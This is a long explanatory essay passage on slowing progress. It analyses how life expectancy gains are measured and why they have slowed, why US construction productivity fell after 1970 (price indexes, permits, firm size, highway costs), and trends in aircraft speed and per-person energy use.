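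Life expectancy can also fall without much change in how long people are likely to live. In the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024*, women's life expectancy drops from 87.71 years in 2020 to 87.09 in 2022, during the pandemic. Girls born in 2022 will not necessarily die seven months sooner than girls born in 2020, because they were babies when the 2022 death rates applied.

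Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in the same year. It describes real lives, but demographers can't calculate it fully until the whole cohort has died, so for people still alive they have to forecast the rest. People born in 1940 had lived 85 years by 2025, so demographers had to project only about 20 more, according to INED, the French demographic institute. For people born in 2000, they have to project 80 years.

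### Why saving a baby adds more than saving an 80-year-old

If 1,000 Japanese girls faced the death rates of 2024 throughout their lives, preventing one death in infancy would give that girl about 87 more years and raise the group's average lifespan by 0.087 years. Preventing one death at age 80 would add about 12 years and raise the average by 0.012. Doctors would have to save about seven 80-year-old women to raise life expectancy as much as by saving one baby.

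Japan can add little to life expectancy by preventing more early childhood deaths, because so few young children die. At 2024 death rates, 251 of every 100,000 girls die before their fifth birthday. Preventing all of those deaths would give women a one-time gain of about 0.22 years, or eleven weeks, in life expectancy.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If every death rate falls by 1 percent, about one death in a hundred is postponed at each age, and each person saved gains the years that someone of that age can still expect. Life expectancy therefore rises by about 1 percent of the average number of years that people lose by dying when they do. Demographers call this average life disparity:

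e† = ∫ d(x) e(x) dx

Life disparity is the average remaining life expectancy at the ages when people die. Zheng, van Raalte and Sasson (2026), in *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries*, calculate that it was about 8.6 years for Japanese women in 2019. If their death rates fell by 2 percent a year, their life expectancy would rise by about 0.17 years (0.02 × 8.6) each year.

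Life disparity is much larger where many children die. If one newborn in ten dies in infancy and would otherwise have lived to 60, infant deaths alone add six years to life disparity. In Japan they now add about 0.16 years. A steady 2 percent annual fall in death rates is exponential progress by the definition used for output, but it adds fewer months to the average life as childhood becomes safer.

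### Where the extra thirty years came from

Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* puts life expectancy in the most advantaged countries at around 50 years in 1900. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* reports that American life expectancy rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007. For most of the century each decade added about three years, so people born around 2000 could expect to live about 30 years longer than people born in 1900.

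Much of the early gain came from lower mortality among children. In Switzerland, each cohort born between 1900 and 1938 lived on average 0.52 years longer than the one before. Lower mortality under age five accounted for 0.24 years of that gain, lower mortality at ages 5 to 20 for 0.06, and lower mortality above age 60 for 0.11. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, 2025) attributes the long rise to lower infant mortality, better nutrition and living standards, and the control of infections such as tuberculosis and cholera. In recent decades, the gains came mainly from fewer deaths from heart disease, strokes and some cancers.

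Japan went through the same change later and faster, and its life tables show both stages.

| Year | Women's life expectancy | Gain over ten years | Share surviving to 65 | Share surviving to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 70.19 | – | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| 1970 | 74.66 | 4.47 | 82.6% | 8.6% |
| 1980 | 78.76 | 4.10 | 88.5% | 16.0% |
| 1990 | 81.90 | 3.14 | 91.3% | 26.3% |
| 2000 | 84.60 | 2.70 | 92.6% | 38.8% |
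| 2010 | 86.30 | 1.70 | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| 2020 | 87.71 | 1.41 | 94.6% | 52.6% |

Japan's gain in life expectancy shrank in every decade after the 1960s, but life expectancy alone does not show that progress against death at high ages was speeding up. The share of women surviving to 90 rose by 2.6 percentage points in the 1960s, 7.4 in the 1970s, 10.3 in the 1980s and 12.5 in the 1990s.

Having fewer child deaths left to prevent cannot fully explain the slowdown in the table, though. Very few Japanese girls died young by 1990, yet the gain in life expectancy per decade still fell by almost half between the 1990s and the 2010s. Improvement in survival to 90 also slowed. The later slowdown must therefore come from changes in adult mortality.

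### Forecasts for people already born

The most thorough study of cohorts is *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, by Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025). They used death rates from 23 rich countries to forecast how long women born between 1939 and 2000 will live. Women born in 1938 were the last whose deaths they could follow up to age 85. For each birth year, they identified the country with the longest-lived women, which they call best practice, and the median country.

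Best-practice life expectancy, meaning that of the leading country, rose by 0.46 years with each birth cohort from 1900 to 1938. Had this continued, women born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average. The researchers used six forecasting methods because each makes different assumptions about how mortality changes. Four, including the one behind the United Nations' population projections, forecast death rates by calendar year, and the other two forecast directly by cohort. The six methods forecast best-practice gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, a reduction of 37 to 52 percent. In the median country, the gain was forecast to fall from 0.48 years per cohort to between 0.20 and 0.27. No cohort reached an average of 100 under any of the six methods.

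Demographers have often been too pessimistic, so the researchers also tested each method they had data for by forecasting the lifespans of the 1919 to 1938 cohorts, which they already knew. The oldest method, Lee–Carter, was off by an average of 2.37 years. That is 79 percent of the gap between its forecast for the next twenty cohorts and the old trend, so a consistent bias could explain most of the slowdown it predicts. But a newer method was off by only 0.36 years, or 13 percent of its gap, and it also predicts a marked slowdown.

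More than half of the slowdown has already been observed. Andrade and colleagues broke down the Swiss figures by age and found that the gain in life expectancy per cohort drops from 0.52 years to 0.20. Smaller improvements in mortality under age five account for 54 percent of the drop, and those under age 20 for 70 percent. Ages above 60 account for only 5 percent. Every cohort in the study had already reached age 20, so deaths before that age are recorded rather than forecast.

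The researchers then considered what would happen if death rates at every age fell twice as fast as they had forecast. The Swiss gain would rise from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the earlier pace. Improvements above age 60 would add 0.21 years per cohort, almost double the 0.11 they added for women born before 1939. So medicine for older people could add far more years than it did for those earlier cohorts, and life expectancy would still rise more slowly.

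Cohort life expectancy is also a poor measure for dating a slowdown in innovation, because it combines the effects of medical care from different decades. For women born in 1938, it reflects both the infant care of the 1930s and the heart drugs of the 1990s. The large gains in early childhood survival for the cohorts of 1900 to 1938 were complete by about 1943, long before the stagnation is supposed to have begun.

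### The longest-lived countries and the broken limits

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, argued in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would have to slow even if medical advances accelerated. In 2024 he and his co-authors tested this using period life expectancy from 1990 to 2019. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that they examined the eight longest-lived countries, including Japan, Switzerland and Spain, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed in almost all of them. The researchers suspect South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions because their large improvements came only in the last 25 years.

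Even in Hong Kong, Olshansky's team estimated that only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 will reach 100. According to a University of Southern Denmark summary of a 2021 paper by James Vaupel and co-authors, most children born this millennium in long-lived countries will become centenarians if progress continues. The forecasts differ because Olshansky's team doubts that the old pace can continue. They calculated that it would require about one in five Japanese women to live past 120 and 6 percent to reach 150.

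Olshansky regards the results as vindication, and he was right about the pace of improvement. But his 1990 paper also called it "highly unlikely" that average life expectancy would exceed 85 years. Japanese women passed 85 by 2005. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare lists Hong Kong's 2024 life expectancy as 88.41 years for women and 82.77 for men, an average above 85.

Other predicted ceilings have fared worse. In 1928 a researcher named Dublin put the maximum possible life expectancy below 65 years, a level women in New Zealand had already passed. Such ceilings were broken an average of five years after publication, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020). The page updates a chart from Oeppen and Vaupel's *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), which shows the highest national life expectancy in each year since 1840. For women, this record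 had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. The paper argued that life expectancy only seems to level off in individual countries, because laggards catch up and leaders fall behind while the record keeps rising.

Record life expectancy has since risen more slowly than their line. Japanese women have ranked first among countries for 41 years in a row. At a quarter of a year per year, their life expectancy would have risen from 84.60 years in 2000 to about 90.9 in 2025, but it reached only 87.33. The pandemic explains little of the shortfall, since the gain from 2000 to 2020 already averaged only 0.16 years per year. Women in Hong Kong, which the ranking of countries leaves out, were also more than two years below the line in 2024.

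Life expectancy may never have risen as steadily as it seemed to. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reassessment published by INED, finds that the pace varied with the kind of disease people were overcoming. Gains were faster during the fight against infections than during the later fight against heart disease. Since the pace has changed before, there is no guarantee that life expectancy will keep rising by three months every year, but these past changes don't show when the gains might end either.

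The strongest historical argument that life expectancy gains could pick up again is the fall in deaths from heart disease. In the 1960s many experts thought that with infections nearly beaten, mortality could fall little further. Then deaths from heart disease and stroke began a long decline that few had expected, helped by blood pressure drugs and a drop in smoking. This happened in the same decades that productivity growth weakened. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues think advances against cancer and dementia could bring a similarly unexpected fall in mortality (*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, 2026).

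### Regions where gains continue

Bonnet and colleagues also assembled death records from 1992 to 2019 for 450 regions within 13 western European countries, home to about 400 million people. They smoothed out random variation in small regions and compared the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy to the tenth with the lowest.

| Average annual gain, in days | 1992–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
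|---|---|---|---|
| Men, highest region | 64 | 85 | 96 |
| Men, top tenth of regions | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |
| Women, highest region | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| Women, top tenth of regions | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, bottom tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |

Life expectancy gains in the weakest regions fell by more than half, while the leading regions, mostly in northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain, kept improving. The researchers take this as evidence that human life expectancy has not reached its limit.

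It is good evidence against a hard ceiling, but weaker evidence that the old pace could return. Women in the highest region gained about 49 days a year over the whole period, roughly half the quarter of a year per year that Oeppen and Vaupel reported. Gains in the top tenth of regions also slowed somewhat in the 2010s. The regions in that group change from year to year, and those that led in the 1990s did slow down. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019. A district can climb like that partly because healthier and richer people move in, which doesn't make anyone live longer.

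### Local causes and a general limit

The slowdown in western Europe does not fit the pattern expected from a biological limit on lifespan. Such a limit should have slowed gains most at the highest ages and in the places where people already live longest. Among women aged 55 to 74, the risk of dying fell by 2.1 percent a year in the 1990s and by 0.7 percent a year in the 2010s. Among men of those ages, the decline slowed from 2.0 to 1.2 percent a year. Between ages 75 and 84, the risk kept falling by around 1.5 percent a year, with no clear trend in the rate of decline.

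Steel and colleagues compared 16 European countries and the four nations of the United Kingdom, and found that the average annual gain in life expectancy fell from 0.23 years in 1990–2011 to 0.15 in 2011–2019. In England it fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In Norway, where people already lived longer than in England, it rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. Slower declines in deaths from heart disease and stroke accounted for the largest part of the general slowdown. Exposure to high body weight had increased in every country since 1990, and earlier improvements in cholesterol stalled or reversed in most of them around 2011.

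It is uncertain how much of the slowdown obesity explains. McCartney and Walsh (2025), in *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities*, cite estimates ranging from 10 percent of the stall among Scottish men to 35 percent among English women, and warn that even these may be too high. They blame public spending cuts after the 2008 financial crisis. They look for a cause that could affect many diseases at once because death rates worsened relative to trend across nearly all causes and ages, most of all among poor people. This is a reasonable argument for including economic policy among the causes, but obesity and poverty also act through many diseases, and it is hard to separate the effects of influences that overlapped in time.

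Zheng and colleagues studied 20 rich countries and found that lifespans became more equal in nearly all of them between 2010 and 2019. But in the United States they became less equal, as drug and alcohol deaths rose among younger adults and deaths from heart disease before old age hardly fell. Canada had a milder version of the same trend. Medical technology did not get worse in either country during that decade.

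Local failures don't explain the slowdown in Japan, however. McCartney and Walsh find that Japan's death rates followed their earlier trend up to 2017–2019, while many other countries did worse than their own trends. Yet Japanese women's gains in life expectancy shrank in the 2010s. It therefore seems that several countries have done worse than medicine allowed, and that even the most successful ones now gain less than they used to.

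### What the slowdown can show about innovation

Life expectancy depends on smoking, diet, poverty and public policy as well as on invention. Better food and housing also contributed when it was rising quickly, so a slower rise is weak evidence that medical innovation has slowed. Death rates by age are more informative because, unlike gains in life expectancy, their declines don't get smaller simply because fewer children die. In western Europe, death rates have fallen steadily since the 1990s for people aged 35 to 54 and 75 to 84. They have fallen less steadily at ages 55 to 74, when the effects of smoking and other habits from earlier decades appear.

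The stagnation hypothesis has a plausible medical version, in which the fight against heart disease produced a second round of easy gains that is now running out. Fewer smokers and cheap blood pressure pills brought large gains, but people can give up smoking only once, and a patient whose blood pressure is already under control gains little from another pill. The slower fall in heart deaths fits this account, but rising obesity would explain it equally well. Mortality figures alone also can't show whether each further year of life now takes more research.

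It would be hard to repeat the twentieth century's thirty-year gain in life expectancy by curing one disease after another. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare calculates that eliminating all deaths from cancer, heart disease and stroke would add 4.86 years to life expectancy for Japanese women and 5.90 years for men. These diseases account for over 40 percent of deaths, but most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

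Life expectancy gains have slowed because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. For a Japanese woman it is 0.7 percent a year at 70, 2.3 percent at 80 and 9.5 percent at 90. Halving the risk at every age would add only about five years of life, because a woman of 80 would then have the present risk of a woman of about 74, and a woman of 90 that of a woman of 85. For the life expectancy of Japanese women to rise from 87 to 100, death rates at every age would have to fall to between a fifth and a sixth of their present level. If death rates fell by a steady 2 percent a year, that would take 80 to 90 years.

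A treatment that slowed ageing would make the risk of death rise more slowly with age and postpone many diseases. Olshansky and his co-authors consider radical life extension implausible this century without such a treatment. William Mair, a Harvard biologist of ageing, accepts their reading of the past but not the pessimism that people may draw from it. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), he notes that worms, flies and mice live longer and develop age-related diseases later when researchers cut their food by 20 or 30 percent. Nobody yet knows whether anything similar works in people. No public health programme tried to slow human ageing between 1990 and 2019, so mortality data from those years can't show whether doing so would extend lives.

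## Why building has become less productive

Output per worker in American construction fell by more than 30 percent between 1970 and 2020, while it doubled in the economy as a whole, according to the Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline*. In the 1950s and 1960s, construction had matched or beaten the rest of the economy. By some estimates cited in Potter's *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025), the industry's productivity in 2010 was only 1.1 times its 1947 level.

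The decline in construction productivity affects the whole economy. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) calculate in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* that if construction productivity had risen by 1 percent a year after 1970, instead of falling by about 1 percent a year, output per worker across the economy would now be about 10 percent higher.

### Counting homes instead of dollars

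Construction's share of American spending has hardly changed since 1950, so the measured decline in construction productivity comes almost entirely from the deflator. From 1950 to 1969, construction prices and overall prices both rose by 2.4 percent a year. From 1970 on, construction prices rose by 5.5 percent a year and overall prices by 3.4 percent. When Goolsbee and Syverson deflated construction spending with the overall price index instead, construction productivity grew nearly as fast as productivity in the whole economy.

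This doesn't prove the construction index is wrong, because a builder who needs more labour and materials for the same house has to charge more. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other causes of the price rise and found little. Materials rose in price about as fast as other goods, construction wages grew only slightly faster than wages elsewhere, and profit margins barely widened. Either builders were using more inputs per building, or the index was missing more and more improvement in quality.

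Goolsbee and Syverson avoided the price index by dividing the number of homes completed each year by the number of people employed in building them. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. For blocks of flats, the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. An older series, which also counts repair workers, fell from 3.1 homes per employee in the early 1970s to 2.1 around 2000.

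But new single-family homes also grew, from an average of 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. Measured in square feet per employee, productivity in single-family building has risen about 0.5 percent a year since 1990, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy. The physical counts are therefore better evidence that productivity stagnated than that it fell steeply.

Goolsbee and Syverson also compared the quantity of building with the quantity of materials and services that builders bought. They found that output per unit of these inputs rose until the late 1960s and then fell for half a century. This suggests growing waste, but the calculation relies on the disputed price index for output, so it isn't independent evidence of the decline.

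The other test was whether construction shifts toward the places where builders are most productive, as it would in a well-functioning market. In census data from 1972 to 2017, states with high construction output per worker did not gain a larger share of national construction, and over five-year periods they tended to lose share. Something may be stopping builders from expanding where they are most productive. But the test measures output by value, so a state may look productive partly because building there is expensive.

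### How much quality the price index misses

Floor space is only one part of a home's quality. New houses also have better insulation and more efficient heating than houses of the 1980s. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, estimate how much of this improvement the official statistics leave out.

The most important deflator is the Census Bureau's price index for new single-family homes, which affects nearly half of measured construction output because statisticians also apply it to other kinds of building. The bureau uses sale prices to estimate what buyers pay for each feature on a list that includes floor area, bathrooms, a garage and air conditioning. It then calculates how the price of a house with a fixed set of these features has changed. The list leaves out insulation, flooring and kitchen counters, so the index counts the extra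 that buyers pay for better ones as inflation.

Garcia and Molloy estimated the error in three ways. First, they priced eight fixed designs using a contractors' cost guide, which specifies a house down to the type of kitchen counter. The cost of these designs rose an average of 3.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2019, the same rate as the official index, which suggests the error is close to zero.

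Next they looked at measures of quality that the bureau doesn't use. Homes that tax assessors rate highly sell for about 18 percent more than otherwise similar homes. Even if every new home had been ordinary in 1987 and excellent in 2019, the index would have overstated price growth by only about 0.5 percentage points a year. Leaving out reductions in energy use would have overstated it by about 0.2 points a year.

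Their last method was a statistical bound, which assumes that the unrecorded features of a house matter as much to its price as the recorded ones. It gave the largest error, 0.8 points a year. They applied that figure to the parts of the industry it could affect and concluded that unmeasured quality lowered productivity growth in construction as a whole by at most about 0.5 points a year. Other errors might add 0.1 points. With these corrections, productivity was roughly flat from 1987 to 2019. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated?* makes a slightly larger correction for 1990 to 2024 and still finds that productivity fell by 0.3 percent a year, compared with 1.0 percent before the correction.

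These estimates start too late to show what happened in the 1970s. Garcia and Molloy cite a 1985 study by the economist Steven Allen, who found that faulty price indexes for non-residential building and a shift towards single-family homes could together explain the weak figures from 1968 to 1978. Counts of homes are more reliable evidence for that decade.

Garcia and Molloy describe a study of 200 individual construction tasks in which productivity rose by an average of 31 percent between 1976 and 1998. They suggest that these gains disappeared at the level of the finished building because the mix of tasks changed and measures such as those for workers' safety added costs. The average single-family home took 6.2 months to complete in the mid-1980s and 7.0 months in 2019. Builders evidently had better tools, so a lack of inventions can't be the whole explanation.

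### The boom before 1970

In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) extend the count of homes back to 1900. The number of homes started per construction worker showed no trend until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until the early 1970s and then fell sharply. During the boom, productivity often grew faster in home building than in car manufacturing. But in 2022 general building contractors started about 0.98 homes per employee, almost the same as in 1939, when they started 0.96. Over roughly the same period, American car makers went from about 5 cars per employee to 25.

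The count exaggerates the decline, because homes have become larger and more construction workers now renovate old homes. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for both, productivity has been flat at best since 1970.

Levitt & Sons, the most famous builder of the boom, bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island in 1947 and eventually built more than 17,000 houses there. The firm divided construction into 26 steps and gave each step its own team, which moved from one nearly identical house to the next. It also assembled as much as it could off-site. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day.

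The boom ended at about the time that American towns began to restrict building more tightly. Court cases about land use, which economists use as a rough measure of these restrictions, became more common after about 1973. The timing suggests a link, but much else changed in the early 1970s. D'Amico and colleagues therefore explain how land-use rules could reduce productivity, and check whether the industry has the features their explanation predicts.

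### How permits could make builders less productive

Their model starts with the chance of getting a permit. A project of b homes wins approval with probability

a(b) = (b₀ / b)^ρ

where b₀ is a project so small that the authorities always approve it, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly they resist larger ones. If ρ is 0, every project goes ahead. If ρ is 0.5, a project four times as large has half the chance of approval. A builder who quadruples the size of a proposal can then expect only twice as many homes from it, and has more to lose if the authorities refuse.

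Builders respond by proposing smaller projects. Running more of them doesn't fully make up the difference, because supervising a hundred sites with two houses each is much harder than supervising two sites with a hundred houses each. In the model, each extra project is less productive than the one before, so firms shrink along with their projects.

Smaller firms then have less reason to invest in technology. A company that develops a faster way to frame a house can use it on every house it builds, so the investment pays off far more for a builder of 10,000 homes than for a builder of ten. The industry loses the savings from large projects and, over time, the improvements that larger firms would have made.

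Rules that make it expensive to start a company usually have the opposite effect on firm size. They keep some competitors out, so the remaining firms grow larger and have more reason to invest. D'Amico and colleagues think this difference could explain why manufacturing productivity kept rising while regulation expanded there too.

### Evidence for the permit explanation

Construction firms are small. In new single-family housing, two fifths of employees work in firms with fewer than five people, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. Large projects' share of new homes has also fallen. D'Amico and colleagues grouped neighbouring homes of the same age into projects and found that the largest 1 percent supplied 37 percent of new homes in 1950–51 and 24 percent in 2018–19. The typical project was a single house throughout, so the decline was among the biggest developments.

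The Conversable Economist's *Why Is Productivity Falling in the US Construction Sector?* (2025) suggests a simpler cause: many urban areas ran out of nearly empty land for large-scale home building decades ago. But D'Amico and colleagues note that Atlanta still has plenty of land, yet developers there buy parcels about as small as those bought elsewhere. Land probably matters too, though, since Garcia and Molloy find that productivity grew faster in metropolitan areas where more of the building was far from the centre.

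Builders are smaller and less productive in places that regulate home building more strictly. D'Amico and colleagues measure strictness with the Wharton index, a survey-based score of how tightly local governments control home building. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco, is associated with about 11 percent lower receipts per construction establishment and 5 percent lower revenue per employee. The direction fits the model, but 5 percent is small compared with the national decline in productivity. Comparing places may understate the effect of regulation if strict rules in many places discourage investment by builders everywhere.

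The evidence that regulation has held back innovation in construction is mixed. Listed construction companies have spent 0.04 percent of their revenue on research and development over the past fifty years, compared with 3.58 percent in manufacturing. Construction's share of American patents fell from 8.5 percent in 1909 to 2.5 percent in 2020. But that share was already falling during the productivity boom, when land-use rules were looser, so regulation can't account for all of the decline.

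The best-known figure from this research is that American home builders would be about 60 percent more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers. It is based on the finding that firms with at least 500 employees build more than four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. Some of this gap exists because more productive builders grow larger. D'Amico and colleagues could not separate this from the effect of size itself, so they calculated the gain under three assumptions.

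| Share of the gap that firm size causes | Gain in homes per employee | Gain in revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| All | 119% | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 45% |
| One tenth | 12% | 9% |

The 60 percent estimate, in the middle row, is based on a guess. The calculation also does not explain why firms are small. Even if size matters as much as that estimate implies, looser land-use rules would not necessarily make house builders as large as car makers.

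Garcia and Molloy test this more directly by estimating how productivity in single-family building changed in each state and about 300 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2019. Connecticut, Rhode Island and Vermont did worst, and heavily regulated Massachusetts, New York and California also did poorly. Of the components of the Wharton index, delays in approving permits were most strongly linked to slow growth. But productivity grew slowly or fell in about 80 percent of states, and regulation, location and the other local characteristics they examined explained only about a quarter of the variation between metropolitan areas.

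### Highways and urban railways

Building public works has become less productive too. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, studied the American Interstate highways, which suit comparison over time because federal standards kept the roads similar from mile to mile and planners had chosen most of the routes before large-scale construction began in 1956. Their *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?* reports that a new mile cost about $8.75 million from 1956 to 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars.

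Real wages and materials prices hardly changed, so they do not explain the increase. Costs also rose about as much after Brooks and Liscow adjusted for terrain and other geographic differences, so the increase did not happen simply because states left the hardest miles until last. Wiebe (2025) repeated the analysis in *Infrastructure costs* and found the results robust.

Rising incomes and house prices account statistically for just over half of the increase, and growth in land-use lawsuits for about a quarter, though these shares may overlap. Income had no clear relationship with highway costs before 1970 but a strong one afterwards. Brooks and Liscow suggest that new laws and court rulings gave residents more influence over government projects, and that richer communities used this influence to get more expensive roads. One result, according to Broadstreet's *Infrastructure revolts*, was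 that routes became more winding. Some of the extra spending therefore bought benefits that mileage doesn't measure, such as keeping a road out of a neighbourhood.

Building costs can differ greatly between countries. D'Amico and colleagues cite New York University's Transit Costs Database, which shows that urban rail projects cost 20 times as much per kilometre in New York as in Seoul. Engineers in both cities can use much the same tunnelling technology, so most of the difference must come from how the cities organise, staff and approve the work. Broadstreet notes that labour costs and staffing may matter more for American underground railways than for highways. Brooks and Liscow believe that the American increase in highway costs is unique, but they had limited evidence from other countries.

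### What other countries add

Weak productivity growth in construction is common abroad. Goolsbee and Syverson report that construction output per worker fell in 16 of 29 countries with OECD data between 1996 and 2019. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for their whole economies. Garcia and Molloy cite a McKinsey study of 38 countries that found slow growth in countries as different as France, Spain, Malaysia and Colombia. According to Construction Briefing's *Construction productivity*, the industry's labour productivity in the European Union has fallen by 4.6 percent since 2015, although the Netherlands was an exception.

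Australia has unusually detailed figures. The Productivity Commission's *Housing construction productivity* (2025) reports that homes completed per hour of work fell by 53 percent over 30 years. After adjusting for larger and better homes, output per hour fell by 12 percent, while in the wider economy it rose by 49 percent. A simple count of homes therefore greatly overstates the fall in productivity.

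The Commission blames slow approvals, frequent changes to a building code of more than 2,000 pages, tiny firms, little innovation and shortages of skilled workers. Large Australian housing developments can take ten years or more, and building often takes up only a small part of that time. The Commission also stresses that construction is difficult to standardise and that each step must wait for the one before, so one delay leads to others. These difficulties exist under any planning system, which makes them a plausible reason for weak growth in so many countries, but they can't by themselves explain why American productivity rose before 1970 and then fell.

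The most direct international test comes from Goldman Sachs economists, who compared changes in regulation with productivity growth across countries. They estimate that tighter regulation since the 1960s has reduced American construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year. The United States tightened its land-use rules more than any other country in the G10, a group of rich economies, and had the sharpest decline in construction productivity. Since 1965 American construction productivity has fallen by 0.6 percent a year while productivity in the wider economy has grown by 1.6 percent, so regulation would explain about a third of the 2.2-point gap. The estimate is uncertain because countries that regulate building more strictly also differ in many other ways.

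Goldman Sachs attributes another part of the gap to technology. Most of the main machines used on building sites, including bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers, were already available in the 1950s. Machinery rose from 4 percent of construction costs in 1948 to 12 percent in 1968, then fell to 10 percent in the 1970s and stayed there. On this view, builders had already made most of the easy gains from mechanisation by 1970.

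### Factory-built housing

Building homes in factories can avoid the problems of building outdoors, and Americans have tried it on a large scale. According to Goldman Sachs, prefabrication supplied about a third of new American homes each year at its peak between 1960 and 1970, but now supplies only 5 percent. Garcia and Molloy say that factory methods allow much more output per worker, and suspect that building codes and other rules have held these methods back. Companies told Australia's Productivity Commission that they hesitate to invest in new methods because the next change to the building code could make those methods obsolete.

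Vipulananda (2026), in *We've forgotten how to build houses*, argues that modern building methods could reverse Australia's decline if widely adopted. That is possible, but prefabrication saves money only when a factory has steady orders for similar buildings, and those are hard to get when projects are small and local rules differ. If D'Amico and colleagues are right, prefabrication suffers from the same fragmentation as ordinary building and can't fix it alone.

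Construction statistics also exclude factories that make wall panels or roof trusses, whose workers and output count as manufacturing, so the construction industry may look stagnant while its suppliers improve. Kuusi, Kulvik and Junnonen make this argument in *Productivity Growth in Construction Value Chains*, which studies the whole supply chain in 12 European countries. If suppliers in the United States had made large savings, though, finished houses should have become cheaper to build. D'Amico and colleagues find that the cost of a basic 1,800-square-foot house, without land, rose by 18 percent more than inflation between 1985 and 2021.

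### What the boom does and does not prove

Between the mid-1930s and 1970, American builders greatly increased the number of homes they built per worker, even though every house still stood on its own plot. Slow progress in building is therefore not inevitable. Levitt & Sons achieved much of its improvement by reorganising work, which suggests that construction can advance without a major invention.

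Looser rules might not bring back the old pace of productivity growth. Some of the early rise was a recovery from the Depression, and the later part relied on newly available machines and large tracts of open land near cities. Builders can't repeat those gains in the same way. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the decline since 1970, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the record is also weak in lightly regulated states and in many other countries. To the extent that regulation is the cause, better building methods, including any that AI might devise, will raise productivity only where builders can get permission to use them on a large scale.

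## Where progress in transport, energy and manufacturing slowed and where it did not

House builders' weak productivity may not be typical of the physical economy, because they work outdoors, on scattered plots and under local permits. Engineers face different problems with aircraft, reactors and solar panels, and can measure progress in miles per hour, kilowatts and dollars per watt.

### Aircraft speed and Concorde

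In 1920 most aeroplanes were still made of wood and fabric, and airliners flew at about 100 miles an hour. By 1970 jets cruised at about 600 miles an hour, and airliners today fly at that speed or slightly slower.

The main obstacle to faster airliners is drag, which rises steeply near the speed of sound (about 660 miles an hour at cruising height), so flying faster takes far more fuel per passenger. Concorde, a British-French airliner that entered service in 1976, flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But fuel prices had soared in 1973 and 1974, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Airlines put only 14 Concordes into service and retired the last in 2003.

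*The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) counts the end of supersonic travel as an abdication, along with the end of the Moon landings and of nuclear plant construction, and compares it to Ming China giving up its treasure fleets. This seems too harsh for Concorde, since airlines offered supersonic flights for 27 years and few passengers would pay the fares. But the American ban on supersonic flight over land closed off many possible routes, so nobody knows how much cheaper a second generation of aircraft might have been. President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban in 2025.

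### Energy use per person

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and futurist, believes that stalled energy use explains much of the disappointment. In Next Big Idea Club's summary of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he says that the energy available to each American grew 2 percent a year from George Washington's time to Jimmy Carter's. He calls this the Henry Adams curve, after a historian who noticed early how fast coal use was growing. In the 1970s the curve flattened at about 10 kilowatts per person, enough to run ten small electric heaters day and night. Another fifty years of 2 percent growth would have brought it to about 27 kilowatts.

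*Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Hall's explanation that so many forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s failed because most of them assumed, at least implicitly, that energy use would keep growing. Flying cars need far more power than ordinary cars, while a pocket telephone needs very little.

The older part of Hall's trend is doubtful. US government estimates, which include firewood, put energy use at about 3.4 kilowatts per person in 1850 and 11 in 1970. Growth averaged 1 percent a year over that period. It reached about 2 percent a year between 1900 and 1920 and again in the 1950s and 1960s, but was much slower for long periods in between and before. The break in the 1970s is real, but it ended a post-war boom rather than two centuries of steady growth.

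Energy is also an input, and people benefit when they get the same light or warmth from less of it. An LED lamp needs about a sixth of the power of an incandescent bulb. Hall's argument is strongest for things that have no low-energy version, such as very fast travel. Even there, expensive energy may have prevented new machines, or a lack of new machines may have kept demand for energy flat. Some energy use also moved abroad when factories did.

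### Nuclear construction in three countries

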